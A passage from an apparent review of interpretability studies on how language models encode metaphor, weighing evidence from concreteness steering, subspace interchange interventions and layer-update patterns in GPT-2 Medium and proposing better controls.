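Steering models along the concreteness direction also affected the text they generated. Ghosh and Jiang asked four models to rewrite 100 figurative sentences "clearly and naturally", without mentioning figurative language. The models produced 39 to 52 literal rewrites without steering, and 67 to 75 when steered towards concreteness. When the models were given literal sentences and steered the other way, they produced only 9 to 15 figurative rewrites, compared with none without steering. For example, "The factory was shut down in 1972" became "The factory closed its door in 1972".

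This means that a direction can detect and steer metaphor even if it does not represent metaphor itself. The finding does not reduce metaphor to abstractness, however. Ghosh and Jiang point out that their direction may also include other properties that go along with concreteness, and that a word can have an abstract sense without being figurative, as in the square root of a number.

The transfer between adjectives and nouns counts against the simplest version of this explanation. "The breeze is cold" and "The breeze is ice" have the same subject, and "ice" is more concrete than "cold", so a direction that tracked only abstract nouns should not transfer well. A direction that tracked a clash between concrete and abstract words would not obviously fit this pair either. A good test would be to swap the subspace between literal sentences such as "The sand is white" and "The idea is new". If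 the subspace tracks metaphor, the answer should stay "literal" for both sentences.

The transfer is not evidence against the second explanation, because both tasks use the same two labels. The prompt contains four labelled examples before the full stop, so the model can already compute the answer at that point. The vector there may encode something like "the next label is *metaphoric*". DAS would readily find this information, since it trains the subspace to change the label. A direction that encodes the answer would also work across domains and parts of speech.

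A high success rate can't rule this out. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with a perfect success rate in a model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The subspace consisted of separate representations of the two words, although it had seemed to represent the relation between them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a more serious problem, in which a learned subspace changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They argue that this is less likely for the vectors passed from layer to layer, which Li and colleagues patched, than for those inside an MLP.

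The generation test is partial evidence against the second explanation. Its prompt doesn't contain the labels "literal" and "metaphoric", and the model has to describe a meaning. If the subspace only selected one of two labels, intervening on it should not turn "slippery" into "unfriendly". So the subspace probably has some connection to meaning, but how much is unclear, because the effect is weak at normal strength and Li and colleagues report no comparison with equally strong interventions along random directions.

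The push may also make the model follow one kind of example in the generation prompt more than the other. Three of the five examples explain metaphorical adjectives in emotional or intellectual terms, and two explain literal adjectives in physical terms. Another way to test for an answer direction would be to switch the labels in the identification prompt, so that the examples call metaphors "literal" and vice versa. If the model follows the new rule, swapping a subspace that represents metaphor should produce the switched label, while swapping one that holds the old answer would produce the wrong label.

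### A pattern across layers

Chakrabarti and colleagues found a broader pattern of layer updates for metaphorical words in five decoders, but this is only a correlation because they did not intervene in the models. The effects are also small. In GPT-2 Medium, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations for 25 purpose-written pairs and 0.17 for 200 pairs from the VU Amsterdam corpus. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.17 means the metaphorical use has the broader pattern in only about 57% of pairs.

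They used the same pairs to estimate the direction and to measure the updates along it, which can make a difference look more reliable than it is. As a check in GPT-2 Medium, they held out each of the 25 pairs in turn, estimated the direction from the other 24, and tested it on the held-out pair. The direction separated the two uses correctly all 25 times. But this test covers the average size of the updates along the direction, not how broad their pattern is.

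The direction also generalised less well to natural text. It separated only 107 of the 200 corpus pairs correctly, which is close to chance. The difference in breadth was still significant, but in earlier layers than before. It appeared again in roughly the original layers only when they estimated a new direction from the corpus pairs.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also compared simple and complex literal sentences, using 10 pairs such as a knife cutting bread and a surgeon cutting through layers of tissue. The average difference in breadth was −0.0005, compared with 0.017 for metaphor. The comparison favours metaphor, however, because they measured the literal pairs along the direction fitted to the metaphors. A direction estimated from literal pairs would be a fairer control, though it would need more than 10 of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave for future work a causal test that would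 suppress variation at some of the scales and check whether the model still interprets metaphors correctly.
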